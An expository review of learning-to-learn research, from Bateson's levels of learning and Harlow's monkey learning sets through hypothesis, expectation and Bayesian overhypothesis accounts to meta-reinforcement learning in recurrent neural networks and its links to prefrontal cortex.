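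In an unpublished manuscript that Guddemi reproduces, Bateson argued that the dolphins had learned something of a higher logical type. Only a class of two or more sessions contained the information that the trainer wanted something new. A single session suggested repeating whatever had just earned a fish. He added that in Harlow's experiments the similarity between problems lay in the objects outside the monkey, while the dolphins had to find a pattern in their own actions.

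A simpler explanation, which Pryor and Chase point out, is that animals vary their behavior more when expected rewards stop, and some of the variations will be new. They describe an experiment in which budgerigars got food only for a call that differed from their most recent ones, up to the last three, and one bird met the requirement by pecking the wall. A dolphin that avoids its latest successful action and tries others could look inventive without any concept of newness. Holth (2012), in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, re-examines the 1969 report and questions whether the trainers had reinforced novelty itself. To settle the matter, experimenters would need other dolphins that lost rewards just as often but earned fish for both old and new actions. Hou's sudden burst of new actions in session 16, and the trainers' later success in bringing the behavior under the control of a signal,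 do suggest that she had learned something about the sessions as a series. *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins* reports that trainers have since used an "innovate" signal with killer whales, dogs and preschoolers. But this evidence doesn't establish whether Hou had the class "new behavior" or a rule such as "not the last one".

### Rates of change or classes of classes

Bateson introduced the levels with an analogy to motion, in which Learning 0 corresponds to position, Learning I to velocity, Learning II to acceleration, and so on. He then defined the levels as choices within a set, changes of the set, and changes of the system of sets, and treated both descriptions as the same hierarchy.

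In Russell's theory they are not. Position, velocity and acceleration along a line are all functions that assign a number to each moment, so they have the same logical type. The same holds for learning curves. If a monkey's score rises by 25 percentage points over its first problem and by 45 over its five-hundredth, the change in the rise is 20 points. That is another number, not a class of numbers. A set of sets, by contrast, does have a higher type than the sets in it. (Bateson's physics was also shaky. He claimed that a particle's acceleration can't change, but a planet's does so constantly as it goes around the sun.)

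Under both definitions, an observer has to compare trials to see Learning I and problems to see Learning II, and Bateson was right that a series of reversals is a set of sets of trials. The definitions classify some cases differently, however. Someone who merely relaxes in the laboratory will memorize the second list of syllables faster than the first. The definition by rates counts this as Learning II, although the person has not changed any set of alternatives. Hou, by contrast, may well have changed the set from which she chose, but the experiment was not designed to measure whether she solved each session's problem in fewer attempts. Harlow's monkeys easily fit the definition by rates, but they fit the definition by sets only with Bateson's additional clause about how the learner divides up experience.

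Bateson called the link between logic and behavior a partial analogy. He used Russell's theory as a guide to classification and did not claim that it proves anything about animals. But he sometimes went further, arguing that no theory of one logical type can explain phenomena of a higher type. He cited Hull, whose mathematical model of rote learning did not cover his subjects' improvement from list to list. This shows only that Hull's model was incomplete. Harlow's error-factor theory covered both levels with one process, and its problems were empirical rather than logical.

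The information argument about the dolphins has a similar flaw. One pairing of a buzzer with meat can't show a dog that the two regularly go together, since only a class of pairings contains that information. By Bateson's reasoning, Pavlov's dog would also have learned something of a higher type, and nothing would count as Learning I. He could reply that the first pairing suggests the right conclusion to the dog, while a single session misled the dolphin. That difference is real and may be why Hou took so long, but it is a difference in how misleading the evidence was, not in logical type.

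The dolphin study is also hard to reconcile with Bateson's argument about rats. He held that the laws of reward for single acts do not carry over to a class of acts such as exploration. Behavior analysts have often cited the 1969 study as proof that rewarding dolphins with fish can reinforce novelty, which is such a class. If they are right, the study is a counterexample to Bateson's rule. If Holth is right, it is much weaker evidence that the dolphins had learned about a class. Bateson's best defense was that the fish had meaning at two levels, marking a particular action as correct and confirming what kind of relationship the dolphin had with the trainer. This is plausible, but it is based on watching animals, not on the theory of types.

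Bateson himself saw one limit of the scheme. The essay depends on the claim that Learning II relates to Learning I as Learning III relates to Learning II. That claim is about the relation between levels, so it doesn't belong to any of them. He concluded that his ladder must branch, and that some kinds of learning belong to none of its levels. He suggested art as an example, because it connects unconscious habits with particular thoughts and actions.

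### Why higher is not better

Tosey thinks later writers on education and management often misread Bateson by treating the levels as a scale of quality, with Learning III as the goal. People learn at several levels at once rather than passing through them in stages, since a student who is learning a subject is also learning what kind of situation a classroom is. Students learn which answers a teacher rewards, whatever the syllabus, and this can help them or hold them back. A way of dealing with a parent may protect a child but later harm the adult's relations with employers. Learning III can free a person from such habits or lead to a breakdown.

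Bateson ranked species by the highest level they can reach. He guessed that flatworms stop at Learning I and mammals other than humans at Learning II, while humans sometimes reach Learning III. But his levels describe the kinds of error a learner can correct, so a higher level doesn't imply fewer errors. Von Neumann's player, for example, plays better than any of these species but never gets past Learning 0.

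## The view that animals learn which hypotheses to try, or what to expect

Bateson argued that learning a type of problem differs in kind from learning an answer. Several psychologists who studied learning sets thought that ordinary learning could do both, without a second level of learning, if it acted on something more general than a single choice. Reward might strengthen rules for choosing, or it might change what an animal expects from objects in general.

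### Rewarding rules instead of choices

Levine published his model in 1959 and extended it in 1965. He assumed that a monkey brings a few possible rules, which he called hypotheses, to every problem. The monkey might always reach to the same side, always pick the object it likes better, or follow "win-stay, lose-shift". It acts on one hypothesis for several trials, and food strengthens that hypothesis in the way other theorists thought food strengthened a response.

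After trial 1, an animal that follows "win-stay, lose-shift" finds the food every time. Reaching left works half the time, because the experimenter shuffles the positions, and picking a favorite object works in half the problems. As Medin summarizes the model, the hypothesis that is rewarded 100% of the time grows stronger, while those rewarded 50% of the time gradually disappear. This may take hundreds of problems because habits that are rewarded only sometimes are hard to break. The improvement carries over to new problems because "win-stay, lose-shift" doesn't refer to any particular object.

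Let w be the share of second-trial choices that follow the right rule. Those choices are all correct, and the others are correct half the time:

trial-2 score = w + (1 − w)/2

Harlow's monkeys averaged 52% on their first eight problems, which gives w = 0.04. A score of 90%, which they passed by the end, gives w = 0.80. On this reading, they went from following the rule on one problem in 25 to following it on four in five. The early figure is rough because it comes from only 64 choices (eight problems for each of eight monkeys), and monkeys that were guessing could easily have scored 52%.

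The score doesn't show what the monkeys were doing on the other problems, so Levine looked at sequences of choices. A monkey that guesses, or that follows the correct object as it moves around at random, will choose the same side three times in a row on a quarter of its problems. A monkey with a fixed position habit will do so on every problem. If a monkey chose one side throughout on 40% of its problems (an invented figure), position habits would account for 20% of the problems, because 20% plus a quarter of the remaining 80% makes 40%. Levine estimated the strength of each hypothesis from some of these patterns and used the estimates to predict how often others would occur. The predictions were generally close. Besides random choice, he found signs of only three hypotheses in monkeys: a preferred side, a preferred object and the right rule.

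The formula fits later trials less well. Harlow's novices chose correctly about 75% of the time after six trials, but with w fixed at 0.04 they would have stayed near 52%. Either the monkeys adopted the rule during a problem, or they were also learning about the objects. Medin complained that hypothesis models mostly describe the beginning and end of training and neglect the change in between.

Scanlon and King (1976), in *Learning and transposition of an extended sameness-difference concept*, used a version of Levine's method to follow that change in seven capuchin monkeys. The monkeys chose between two rows of three blocks, and each row contained two identical blocks and a different one. Food was always under the row with the different block in the middle. After 60 days, four monkeys had learned this rule and three had not. The four gave up their position habits early, chose more or less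 at random for a long time, and then began to follow the rule. The other three kept their position habits until the last ten days, when their choices became more random.

Harlow had described a steady decline of errors, but these monkeys went through a stage in which they had dropped the old habit but not yet found the rule. The researchers labelled a sequence of choices "random" if it fitted none of the seven rules on their list, so the monkeys may have been trying other rules during this stage.

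### Reward as information

Levine's model still assumes that reward strengthens something. Hull's school favored a simpler theory, that reward automatically strengthens the choice that came before it. Experimenters tested this theory by giving monkeys problems that should be very hard to learn if it were true. In a "win-shift" series, the monkey's first choice is always rewarded with food, and on the second trial only the other object is rewarded. In a "lose-stay" series, the first choice is never rewarded, and the monkey has to choose the same object again to get food.

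Medin reviewed several of these studies. Different groups of monkeys had to learn win-stay, win-shift, lose-stay and lose-shift, and win-stay was by far the hardest. In a few experiments the monkeys never learned it. If reward automatically strengthened the choice before it, win-stay should have been easy. Medin had no clear explanation, but he thought the monkeys' interest in novelty might play a part.

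A. J. Riopelle, another student of learning sets, replaced the food on trial 1 with a marble. The marble told the monkey which object would pay on trials 2 to 6. For some groups it was the object they had just chosen, and for others it was the one they had left alone. Monkeys that learned to stay with an object after finding a marble did at least as well as monkeys that learned to stay after finding food. Nobody can eat a marble, so its value must have lain in what it told the monkey. (Food may even have distracted the monkeys from the object on top of it.)

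In another experiment, the correct object had food under it on only some trials. Experienced monkeys coped when the food was there 75% of the time, but not when it was there 50% or 25% of the time. The experimenter then put a colored marker under each object, one color for the correct object and another for the wrong one. He changed the colors with every problem, so a monkey could work out what they meant only after it had found food once. The markers improved performance at both 50% and 25%, although the amount of food available was the same.

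This evidence counts heavily against automatic strengthening but not against Levine's model, in which "win-shift" can be a hypothesis like any other. Later work on rats raises a different problem for the model. In *Retention period differentially attenuates win–shift/lose–stay relative to win–stay/lose–shift performance in the rat*, rats followed win-shift, lose-stay and win-stay, lose-shift about equally well when they had to remember an outcome for one second, but did better with win-stay, lose-shift at five seconds. Gruber and Thapa (2016), in *The Memory Trace Supporting Lose-Shift Responding Decays Rapidly after Reward Omission*, found that rats' tendency to switch after a failure faded quickly between trials. It was not positively correlated with their tendency to stay after a success, and it persisted throughout training even though it brought no benefit. They concluded that the two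 tendencies depend on separate brain mechanisms.

If the same holds for monkeys, "win-stay, lose-shift" is a description of two habits rather than one hypothesis, and Harlow's veterans had acquired both.

### Does the rule push out the memory?

Frank Restle published a more abstract theory in 1958. He sorted the cues that a monkey might use into three types:

- Type a cues are valid in every problem of the series, such as being the object that had food under it last time.
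- Type b cues are valid within one problem only, such as being the thimble.
- Type c cues are never valid, such as being on the left.

A monkey forms a learning set by coming to rely on type a cues and ignore the other two types. Restle put this into equations and found parameter values that reproduced the learning curves of earlier studies, both within and across problems. Many theories can fit existing curves, but this one also makes a riskier prediction. An experienced monkey that ignores type b cues should remember nothing about the thimble, so it should have to guess if the thimble comes back a day later.

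An experiment by Riopelle in 1953 seemed to show that monkeys learn to stop carrying answers over from one problem to the next. He gave untrained monkeys six problems a day for 63 days, and the sixth was the first or the fourth with the correct answer reversed. At first the monkeys chose wrongly on 80% of the first trials of the reversed problem, because they remembered the old answer. By the end they chose wrongly on only 60%.

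Medin describes two later studies that contradicted this inference. Stollnitz and Schrier repeated the experiment with monkeys that already had learning sets, and these averaged only 17% correct on the first trial of a reversal because they remembered the old answer well and chose it again. Schrier then gave another group 13 weeks of practice. His rhesus monkeys improved, and one of them scored significantly above chance on the first trial. Forgetting the old answer could only have brought that monkey to 50%, so it must have remembered the answer and chosen the opposite.

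Direct tests also show that monkeys can remember individual problems. When Harlow's laboratory accidentally repeated 90 problems after a month, its young monkeys beat chance on the first trial. Four monkeys in another study got 90% right on problems they had last seen between 30 and 210 days earlier, though only after unusually thorough training. Memory is less reliable after brief training. Lougee (1971), in *Retention of information by object discrimination learning set experienced northern bluejays*, gives the figures from the unpublished 1966 study in which preferences for particular objects had resurfaced. The monkeys had three trials on each of eight problems, then chose correctly 75% of the time after a four-minute delay, 68% after an hour and 65% after a day. After a day, they scored about 78% on problems where their first choice had been right and 53% where it had been wrong.

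The formula for w gives a rough estimate of how much the monkeys remembered. If a monkey that has forgotten a problem goes back to its favorite object, it is right half the time on average, because this helps on problems where the favorite was correct and hurts equally on the others. A score of 65% then means that the monkeys remembered about 30% of the problems, which is far from perfect but well above the zero that Restle's theory implies.

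Blue jays show the opposite pattern. Lougee tested five that had each solved several hundred problems and then gone five months without any. They chose correctly on trial 2 in two-thirds of their first twelve new problems, a level that untrained jays in an earlier study had needed at least 100 problems to reach. But when he put a delay between trials, the birds forgot what they had learned about the particular objects within minutes.

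The jays kept a general skill for months without remembering the objects, which is good evidence that the skill is separate from memory for the objects. The monkeys kept both, which refutes Restle's claim that animals gain the rule by discarding everything specific, but doesn't show that the monkeys lack a rule.

### A prior over hypotheses

A later theory explains how an animal could learn about single problems and the whole series at the same time. The philosopher Nelson Goodman imagined someone emptying several bags of marbles and finding that each holds a single color, either black or white. If one marble drawn from the next bag is black, the person can reasonably conclude that the rest are too, because they have learned from the earlier bags that every bag is uniform. Goodman called a general belief of this sort an overhypothesis, since it determines which hypotheses about the new bag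 are worth considering.

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed how a learner could acquire such a belief with Bayes' rule. Their model has two numbers for the stack as a whole. One, β, is the average share of black marbles across all the bags. The other, α, measures how mixed each bag tends to be. When α is near 0, almost every bag is a single color, and when α is large, each bag looks like the stack in miniature. For a learner that knows both numbers and has drawn one black marble from a new bag,

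expected share of black in the new bag = (αβ + 1)/(α + 1)

With β = 0.5, the answer is 0.75 when α = 1 and 0.99 when α = 0.02. The model starts with vague priors on α and β and updates them with data from each bag. After twenty uniform bags, it predicted that a new bag would be 99% black, while a version with fixed α and β still predicted 75%.

For a monkey, each problem is like a bag, and each trial is a draw that shows which object has the food. On this view, learning to learn means acquiring the right prior. *Structure learning in action* similarly interprets Harlow's monkeys as slowly learning the structure of the task and then quickly adjusting a single parameter, the identity of the rewarded object.

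Suppose a monkey chooses each object in proportion to how strongly it expects food there. Its trial-2 score is then the expected share in the formula, with β = 0.5. A score of 52% corresponds to α = 24 and a score of 90% to α = 0.25. These are Levine's numbers in another notation, since w = 1/(1 + α). A trial-2 score therefore can't show whether a monkey follows the right rule on four problems in five or holds a fairly strong expectation on all of them. The assumption about how the monkey chooses matters, because real monkeys don't start out getting trial 2 right on every problem, as they would if they always chose the likelier object, whatever the value of α.

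In Kemp and colleagues' model, a learner allowed to draw 64 marbles became most confident that bags are uniform when it drew two from each of 32 bags. If it draws 32 from each of two bags, it learns a lot about those two but little about bags in general, and a single marble from each bag gives no evidence of whether bags are mixed. By this standard, Harlow's first 32 problems, at 50 trials each, were an inefficient way to teach. He could have fitted 800 two-trial problems into the same 1,600 trials. A real monkey may need more than two trials to notice and remember what happened, so the best number of trials per problem could be higher.

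Children provide some evidence for the theory. In a 2002 experiment by the psychologist Linda Smith and her colleagues, 17-month-olds learned names for four made-up categories, each with two objects of the same shape but different sizes, colors and textures. After eight weeks, the experimenters showed them a new object with a new name and asked them to pick another with that name from three choices. The children picked the object of the same shape 70% of the time. Children do not normally do this at 19 months. The model of Kemp and colleagues, given the same eight objects, also generalized by shape.

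The model failed to predict another result of the experiment. Children who got the same training without the names did not extend what they had learned to new categories. The model predicts that they should have, as long as they understood which objects belonged together.

Kemp and colleagues said explicitly that their model describes a computation, not a mechanism in the brain. The model also needs someone to supply a prior at the top level. Still, it weakens Bateson's case that learning about a class needs a different sort of learning, because a single rule of inference updates all its levels of knowledge together. The model can even learn the upper level first. In one simulation, the learner drew two marbles from each of 32 bags, most of them mixed, and became surer about the stack of bags than about any single bag.

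### Learning what to expect

Medin wanted to explain learning sets without an abstract rule. In his theory, a monkey facing a problem considers four cues, the two objects and the two sides. It predicts the reward for each cue and responds to the one with the highest prediction. The outcome then raises or lowers the prediction for that cue. The monkey's predictions for new objects come from similar objects in earlier problems.

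Both new objects inherit the same amount, so neither has an advantage on trial 1, but the inheritance still helps. In an invented example, each outcome moves a prediction by 0.05, up after food and down after none. A novice monkey expects little from objects (0.40 each) and a little more from sides (0.50 each), so it chooses by side. Even if it responds to the thimble and finds food, its prediction for the thimble rises only to 0.45, and it goes back to choosing by side.

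Over many problems, monkeys come to value objects more than sides, because choosing by side is rewarded half the time, while choosing by object is rewarded more often as soon as the monkey learns anything within a problem. An experienced monkey might start a new problem with a value of 0.80 for each object and 0.50 for each side. If it chooses the thimble and is rewarded, the thimble's value rises to 0.85, above the bottle cap's 0.80, and the monkey stays with the thimble. If it is not rewarded, the thimble's value falls to 0.75 and the monkey switches to the bottle cap. The monkey behaves exactly as if it followed "win-stay, lose-shift", though it has learned only that objects are worth attending to. Medin concluded that monkeys learn "what to expect" more than they learn how to learn.

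The example also fits the monkeys' trouble with reversals. After several successes the thimble might stand at 0.95. One failure lowers it to 0.90, still well above the cap, so the monkey will wrongly choose the thimble several more times. A true "win-stay, lose-shift" rule would make it switch after one failure.

Thomas (2012), in *Learning set formation and conceptualization*, also doubts that animals need the rule. He suggests that they may become efficient at rote learning, so that a monkey associates object A with food whether it chose A on trial 1 and found the food or chose B and found nothing. But a monkey that chose B has not yet seen A rewarded when trial 2 begins, so it can only be avoiding B. In an experiment in Medin's review that supports this, experienced pigtail monkeys scored 85% on trial 2 when a new object replaced the one they had not chosen on trial 1, but scored at chance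 when it replaced the one they had chosen.

Thomas also does not explain how rote learning becomes so efficient. Murray and Gaffan (2006), in *Prospective memory in the formation of learning sets by rhesus monkeys*, considered the possibility that monkeys learn to decide on their next choice in advance and remember the decision until the next trial.

Medin's theory easily accounts for memory of single problems, since every object keeps its own prediction. It has more trouble with win-shift, because if food raises the prediction for the object that the monkey chose, the monkey should choose it again. Medin replied in a footnote that food could lower the prediction once training has taught the monkey that a rewarded object will have no food on the next trial. But then the prediction depends on what happened on the last trial, whichever object was involved, and whether an object was just rewarded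 is one of Restle's abstract type a cues. The theory can therefore explain win-shift only by including some of the abstraction that Medin wanted to avoid.

### Varied problems and reversals

Experiments on variety help to separate the accounts. Monkeys gained no clear advantage from 2,000 trials on six repeated problems, which is unsurprising on the overhypothesis account, because six problems are only six bags. In 1955 Riopelle gave five monkeys 216 problems made from four objects, using every possible pairing and making either member of a pair correct. When the monkeys moved on to new objects, they did very well at once. The overhypothesis account can explain this because, although they had seen few objects, they had seen many changes in which object was correct.

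A 1968 study of stumptail monkeys fits the account less well. Three groups had ten problems a day. One group had new objects in all ten. The other two had three problems with new objects and seven with familiar ones, and for one of these groups the experimenters assigned the reward among the familiar objects at random. On a final series of entirely new problems, the group that had always had new objects did best. On this account, the monkeys with random assignments should have done as well, because they had also seen the answers change often. Variety in the objects seems to help, as Medin's theory would predict, because a monkey that has met more objects is more likely to find that a new one resembles something familiar. Memories of earlier answers may also have confused the monkeys, though this should matter less on new objects than on familiar ones.

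The best evidence for an abstract rule comes from chimpanzees. In the early 1960s Ronald Schusterman trained them on repeated reversals of a single problem. When he switched them to a series of new problems, they immediately scored well on trial 2. They had seen almost no variety of objects from which expectations could generalize, but a rule of following the last outcome would transfer completely. Similar training helped two species of macaque much less.

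A learned prior can explain why training on ordinary problems transfers only partly to reversals, whereas a bare "win-stay, lose-shift" rule can't. An animal that has met only problems whose answers never change has no reason to expect a switch. An animal trained on reversals has learned to let the latest outcome override earlier ones, and this habit also works on ordinary problems.

Researchers still often treat faster learning as a sign of an abstract rule. *Serial visual reversal learning in captive black-handed spider monkeys, Ateles geoffroyi* reports that the monkeys needed an average of 25.8 sessions to master their first reversal and 11.5 to master their fourth, and cites the common view that animals that improve across problems in this way can form a rule. But stronger hypotheses, better priors and higher expectations could all produce the same improvement. To show that the spider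 monkeys had a rule, experimenters would have to switch them to new objects, as Schusterman did with his chimpanzees, and see whether they choose correctly on the second trial of the first problem with those objects.

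## The machine-learning view: training can produce a second learning algorithm

Experimenters can only infer from a monkey's choices whether it has acquired a rule, a prior or a set of expectations. Artificial neural networks allow a more direct test. Researchers can train a network on many problems of one kind, freeze its weights and give it a new problem. If its choices still improve from trial to trial, the slow training must have built a second, faster way of learning that relies only on the network's activations.

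### From self-improving programs to recurrent networks

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), on learning to learn. He argued that a small number of algorithms could not capture learning, because different domains call for different strategies, so a system should learn its strategies too. Every problem then involves at least two tasks, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. Schmidhuber wanted to add further levels beyond the second.

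His experiments fell far short of this. He put pressure on a small self-extending programming language to organize itself, but admitted that the results showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the available computers were much too weak. In his 2020 overview, *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, he counts the thesis as the first of his many publications on a topic that became popular only in the 2010s.

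A learning rule determines how much each connection in a network changes after an experience. Researchers usually write this rule by hand, but in 1991 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed writing it as a formula with adjustable numbers and searching for the values that made networks learn well.

Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt gave the field a definition in the introduction to the 1998 book *Learning to Learn*. A system meta-learns if, on average, its performance improves faster in each new task than in past ones. Experimenters had measured this in monkeys as a rise in the slope of p(k, t).

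Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent*, found a simple way to get this effect from a network. They trained it to predict the output of a function, using a different function from the same family in every episode (one run through a single task). At each step, the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one. If the family consists of straight lines through zero, a network that has learned this needs only one example, such as an input of 2 with an answer of 6, to predict that an input of 5 will give 15. After enough training, their network kept improving within new tasks even when its weights were frozen.

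### How a network with frozen weights can learn

Hochreiter's group used a recurrent network, which carries a list of activations, called its state, from each step to the next:

(output, new state) = f(input, old state)

Freezing the weights fixes the function f, but the state can still change with every input, so the network can respond differently to the same input at different times.

Two teams extended the method to reinforcement learning in November 2016. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, worked mainly at DeepMind, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, at Berkeley and OpenAI. Their training procedures have the same basic steps:

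1. The program draws a new problem at random from a family and resets the network's state.
2. The network chooses an action.
3. At the next step, the network receives the action it just took, the reward that followed and anything new it can see.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the episode ends.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, to raise the total reward over whole episodes.

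The same weights have to work for every problem in the family, so only the state can record which choice is right in the current one. Training therefore favors weights that store useful evidence in the state and use it to make good choices. It also favors exploration, because an early choice that brings little reward can raise the episode's total reward if it improves later choices.

The reward input is essential. When Wang and colleagues removed it, their networks performed at chance.

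### What changes during one episode

The simplest test problem is the two-armed bandit, which has two levers, or arms, that each pay out with an unknown probability. Suppose a network has trained on bandits whose two payoff rates are unrelated and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If it has learned to use its evidence fully, its state must hold the equivalent of the number of wins and losses on each arm. The expected payoff of an arm is then

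(wins + 1)/(pulls + 2)

Another network has trained on bandits whose two win rates always add up to 1. For this network, a loss on the left arm is as strong evidence that the right arm is good as a win on the right arm would be. The table shows what each network should expect from the arms as both go through the same invented episode.

| Pull | Result | Expected payoffs if the rates are unrelated (left, right) | Expected payoffs if the rates add up to 1 (left, right) |
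|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 1: left | No reward | 0.33, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| 2: right | Reward | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| 3: right | No reward | 0.33, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 4: right | Reward | 0.33, 0.60 | 0.33, 0.67 |

The activations hold everything that changes from row to row. The weights, which differ between the two networks, determine how each result changes the state and how the state leads to the next choice. After the loss on pull 3, both networks do better to stay with the right arm, although "win-stay, lose-shift" would make them switch. At the end of the episode, the program resets the state, and the networks keep no information about these two arms.

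### MAML changes the weights instead

Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published a different method in 2017, called model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML. Its inner loop updates the network's weights with one or a few steps of gradient descent on examples from a new task, so it cannot run if the weights are frozen. The outer loop searches for starting weights from which these steps work well across the family of tasks. It therefore learns only where gradient descent should start, whereas in a recurrent network the outer loop shapes the inner algorithm itself, including how it explores.

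The practical difference may be smaller than this suggests. Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues found in 2020 that MAML networks adapt mostly by reusing features they already have, and that most of their layers change little during the inner loop.

### Learned exploration

Wang and colleagues trained a network with 48 recurrent units on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new ones. The network lost less reward than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index. The Gittins index is Bayes-optimal for such problems, meaning that no other strategy earns more on average given the true prior. The result somewhat overstates the method's typical performance because it averages the best five of 100 training runs with different settings, although the team chose the five on one half of the test episodes and scored them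 on the other half.

In another experiment, the network had to give up immediate reward to get information. Nine of eleven arms gave a reward of 1, and one gave 5. The last gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount revealed which arm gave 5. A random pull among the first ten arms earns 1.4 on average, and the informative arm earns only 0.55. But the network had five pulls, so using one on the informative arm and four on the best arm earns 20.55 on average, while searching the ten arms one by one earns about 11. The trained network pulled the informative arm first. Bateson had described this kind of exploratory move in von Neumann's ideal player, which makes it by calculation, whereas the network learned it through training.

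Duan and colleagues compared their network with several hand-designed algorithms, including the Gittins index, on bandits of different sizes. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network scored 83.5 on average and the Gittins index 82.8, which the network could beat because the team used an approximation of the index. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network scored 438.9 and the index 463.7. The team then trained the same type of network to imitate the index, and it matched the index's score. So the network could represent a better inner algorithm, but reinforcement learning in the outer loop had not found it.

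The pattern was similar in small random environments with ten states and five actions. Over 10 episodes in the same environment, the network scored 156.2 and the best hand-designed method scored 150.2. Over 100 episodes, the network scored 1,913.7 and the best hand-designed method scored 1,973.9.

### Harlow's task for networks

Wang and colleagues also turned Harlow's experiment into a task on a simulated screen. The network received an image of 84 by 84 pixels and could turn its view left or right. First it had to hold a small cross in the center of its view. Two pictures then appeared, and it chose one by turning toward it. Choosing one picture always earned a point and choosing the other always lost a point, whichever side they were on. After each problem, the program replaced both pictures. The team then froze the weights and tested the network on 1,000 pictures that had not appeared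 in training.

The networks that mastered the task chose at chance on trial 1 and almost always correctly from trial 2, whichever picture they had tried first. In a 2018 paper on the prefrontal cortex (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick), the team repeated the experiment with six trials per problem, as in Harlow's. The learning curves at successive stages of training closely resembled Harlow's. Early in training, the networks improved slowly within each problem, and by the end they needed only one trial.

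The resemblance holds only for the networks that succeeded. The team trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seeds, and the published curves average the 14 that reached the top level. Training also took far longer than Harlow's 344 problems, with about 100,000 episodes on each of 32 parallel threads. The networks spent much of it learning to see the pictures and keep facing the screen, which a monkey can do before the experiment starts. Even after first scoring above chance, a successful network typically needed several thousand more episodes to reach its best performance.

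To check that the networks were not using some simpler strategy, the team trained them on a variant in which the wrong picture was new on every trial. The networks did just as well, but this is a weak check, because from trial 2 on they could solve the variant without using the reward, by always choosing the picture they had seen before. A harder version mentioned in the 2016 paper is more convincing. One picture stayed throughout each problem and was correct in some problems and wrong in others, while its partner was new on every trial. Choosing by familiarity alone would score 50% there, but the networks solved it.

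These networks fit Harlow's description of a learning set better than monkeys do, because a network with frozen weights and a state that resets after every problem forgets the individual problems. A closer model of a monkey would keep changing its weights to store old answers while using its activations for the current problem.

One-trial learning on Harlow's task also doesn't show where a learner stores the answer. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks* (2022) describes a network that changes its own connections during an episode, using a rule that the outer loop learned. The paper reports that the network solved a simplified version of Harlow's task, in which the agent moved along a line toward one of two values. The connections ended up different each time, but every version performed optimally.

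### Reversals and the prefrontal cortex

The 2018 paper proposed that the brain has the same two loops. In the standard theory, dopamine cells signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, and this signal slowly changes the connections between brain cells. Wang and colleagues suggested that this slow learning is the outer loop, which trains a network made up of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and the deeper structures connected to it. The activity of that network would be the inner loop, which learns within a task without changing the connections.

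They supported this with six simulations, including one of the Harlow task. Another reproduced an experiment on reversals by Ethan Bromberg-Martin and colleagues. A target appeared on the left or the right, and the monkey had to look at it. Only one side gave juice at a time, and the sides switched without warning. Once a monkey found that one side had changed, its dopamine cells responded differently to the other side too, before it had experienced any change there. A learner that only strengthens or weakens what it has just experienced would not do this.

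The team trained a network of 48 units on 100,000 episodes of five trials, with an even chance of a switch at the start of each episode. With the weights frozen, the network's prediction errors reflected the same inference. Its activity formed separate clusters depending on which side was rewarded, and it jumped from one to the other after a single surprising outcome. The monkeys' dopamine cells responded less strongly to inferred changes than to experienced ones, a difference the network did not reproduce.

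Another simulation shows how far the inner algorithm can differ from the outer one. People learn faster from each outcome when payoffs change often than when they are stable. A network with frozen weights did the same, and about 37% of its units tracked how changeable the payoffs were. Its learning rate within a task, estimated from its choices, was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 the outer loop had used to adjust its weights.

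The simulations show that two loops could produce the animal data, but not that brains work this way. The team aimed for qualitative resemblance and mostly modeled the whole prefrontal cortex as one uniform network. There is now some direct evidence from animals. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a reversal-learning experiment in which improvement between sessions depended on changes in the connections of the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on that area's ongoing activity. The theory predicts this division. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (2026) reports recordings from rats that learned a new rule about how food sites emptied and refilled. As they learned it, the activity patterns in their medial prefrontal cortex changed in a way that altered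 how the network updated the value of each option. The recordings fit the theory but can't, on their own, show that the changes caused the faster learning.

### Is the inner algorithm the best possible one?

After enough training on a family of problems, a network's inner algorithm should approach the Bayes-optimal one for that family. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why this happens even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into the network.

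Suppose a network has to predict where the monkey's raisin will be, again with nine "same" problems for every "random" one. In 1,000 training problems, 900 are "same" and 100 are "random". The raisin is under the same object on trials 1 and 2 in all 900 "same" problems and about 50 of the "random" ones, or 950 in total. In 925 of these, it is under that object again on trial 3. The training program penalizes inaccurate predictions, and the best single prediction for these 950 cases is a 925/950 chance, or about 97%, that the raisin will stay under the same object. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The network can learn it by fitting the data well, without calculating a posterior, because the training data contain each type of problem in the right proportions.

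The argument also implies that a network trained to predict tosses of a coin of unknown bias should store the counts of heads and tails. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so heads-tails and tails-heads should lead to the same state. Ortega and colleagues trained a predictor with 20 recurrent cells on such coins. When they plotted its states in two dimensions, the result closely resembled the predicted grid of counts.

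*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the claim on 14 small tasks whose optimal solutions could be computed. Ten were prediction tasks and four were two-armed bandits, all with episodes of 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents, and separate training runs converged on the same behavior.

They then tested whether the networks also work like the optimal agent internally. They trained a translator to turn each network state into a state of the optimal agent, and found that the optimal agent produced the same output as the network from the translated state. Translation in the other direction often failed, probably because the networks kept distinctions that the optimal agent drops, such as the order of heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. One of their controls showed that similar states are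 weak evidence by themselves, so comparing outputs is a better test. Even untrained networks often had states that were easy to translate, because a large recurrent network tends to give every history its own state before it has learned anything.

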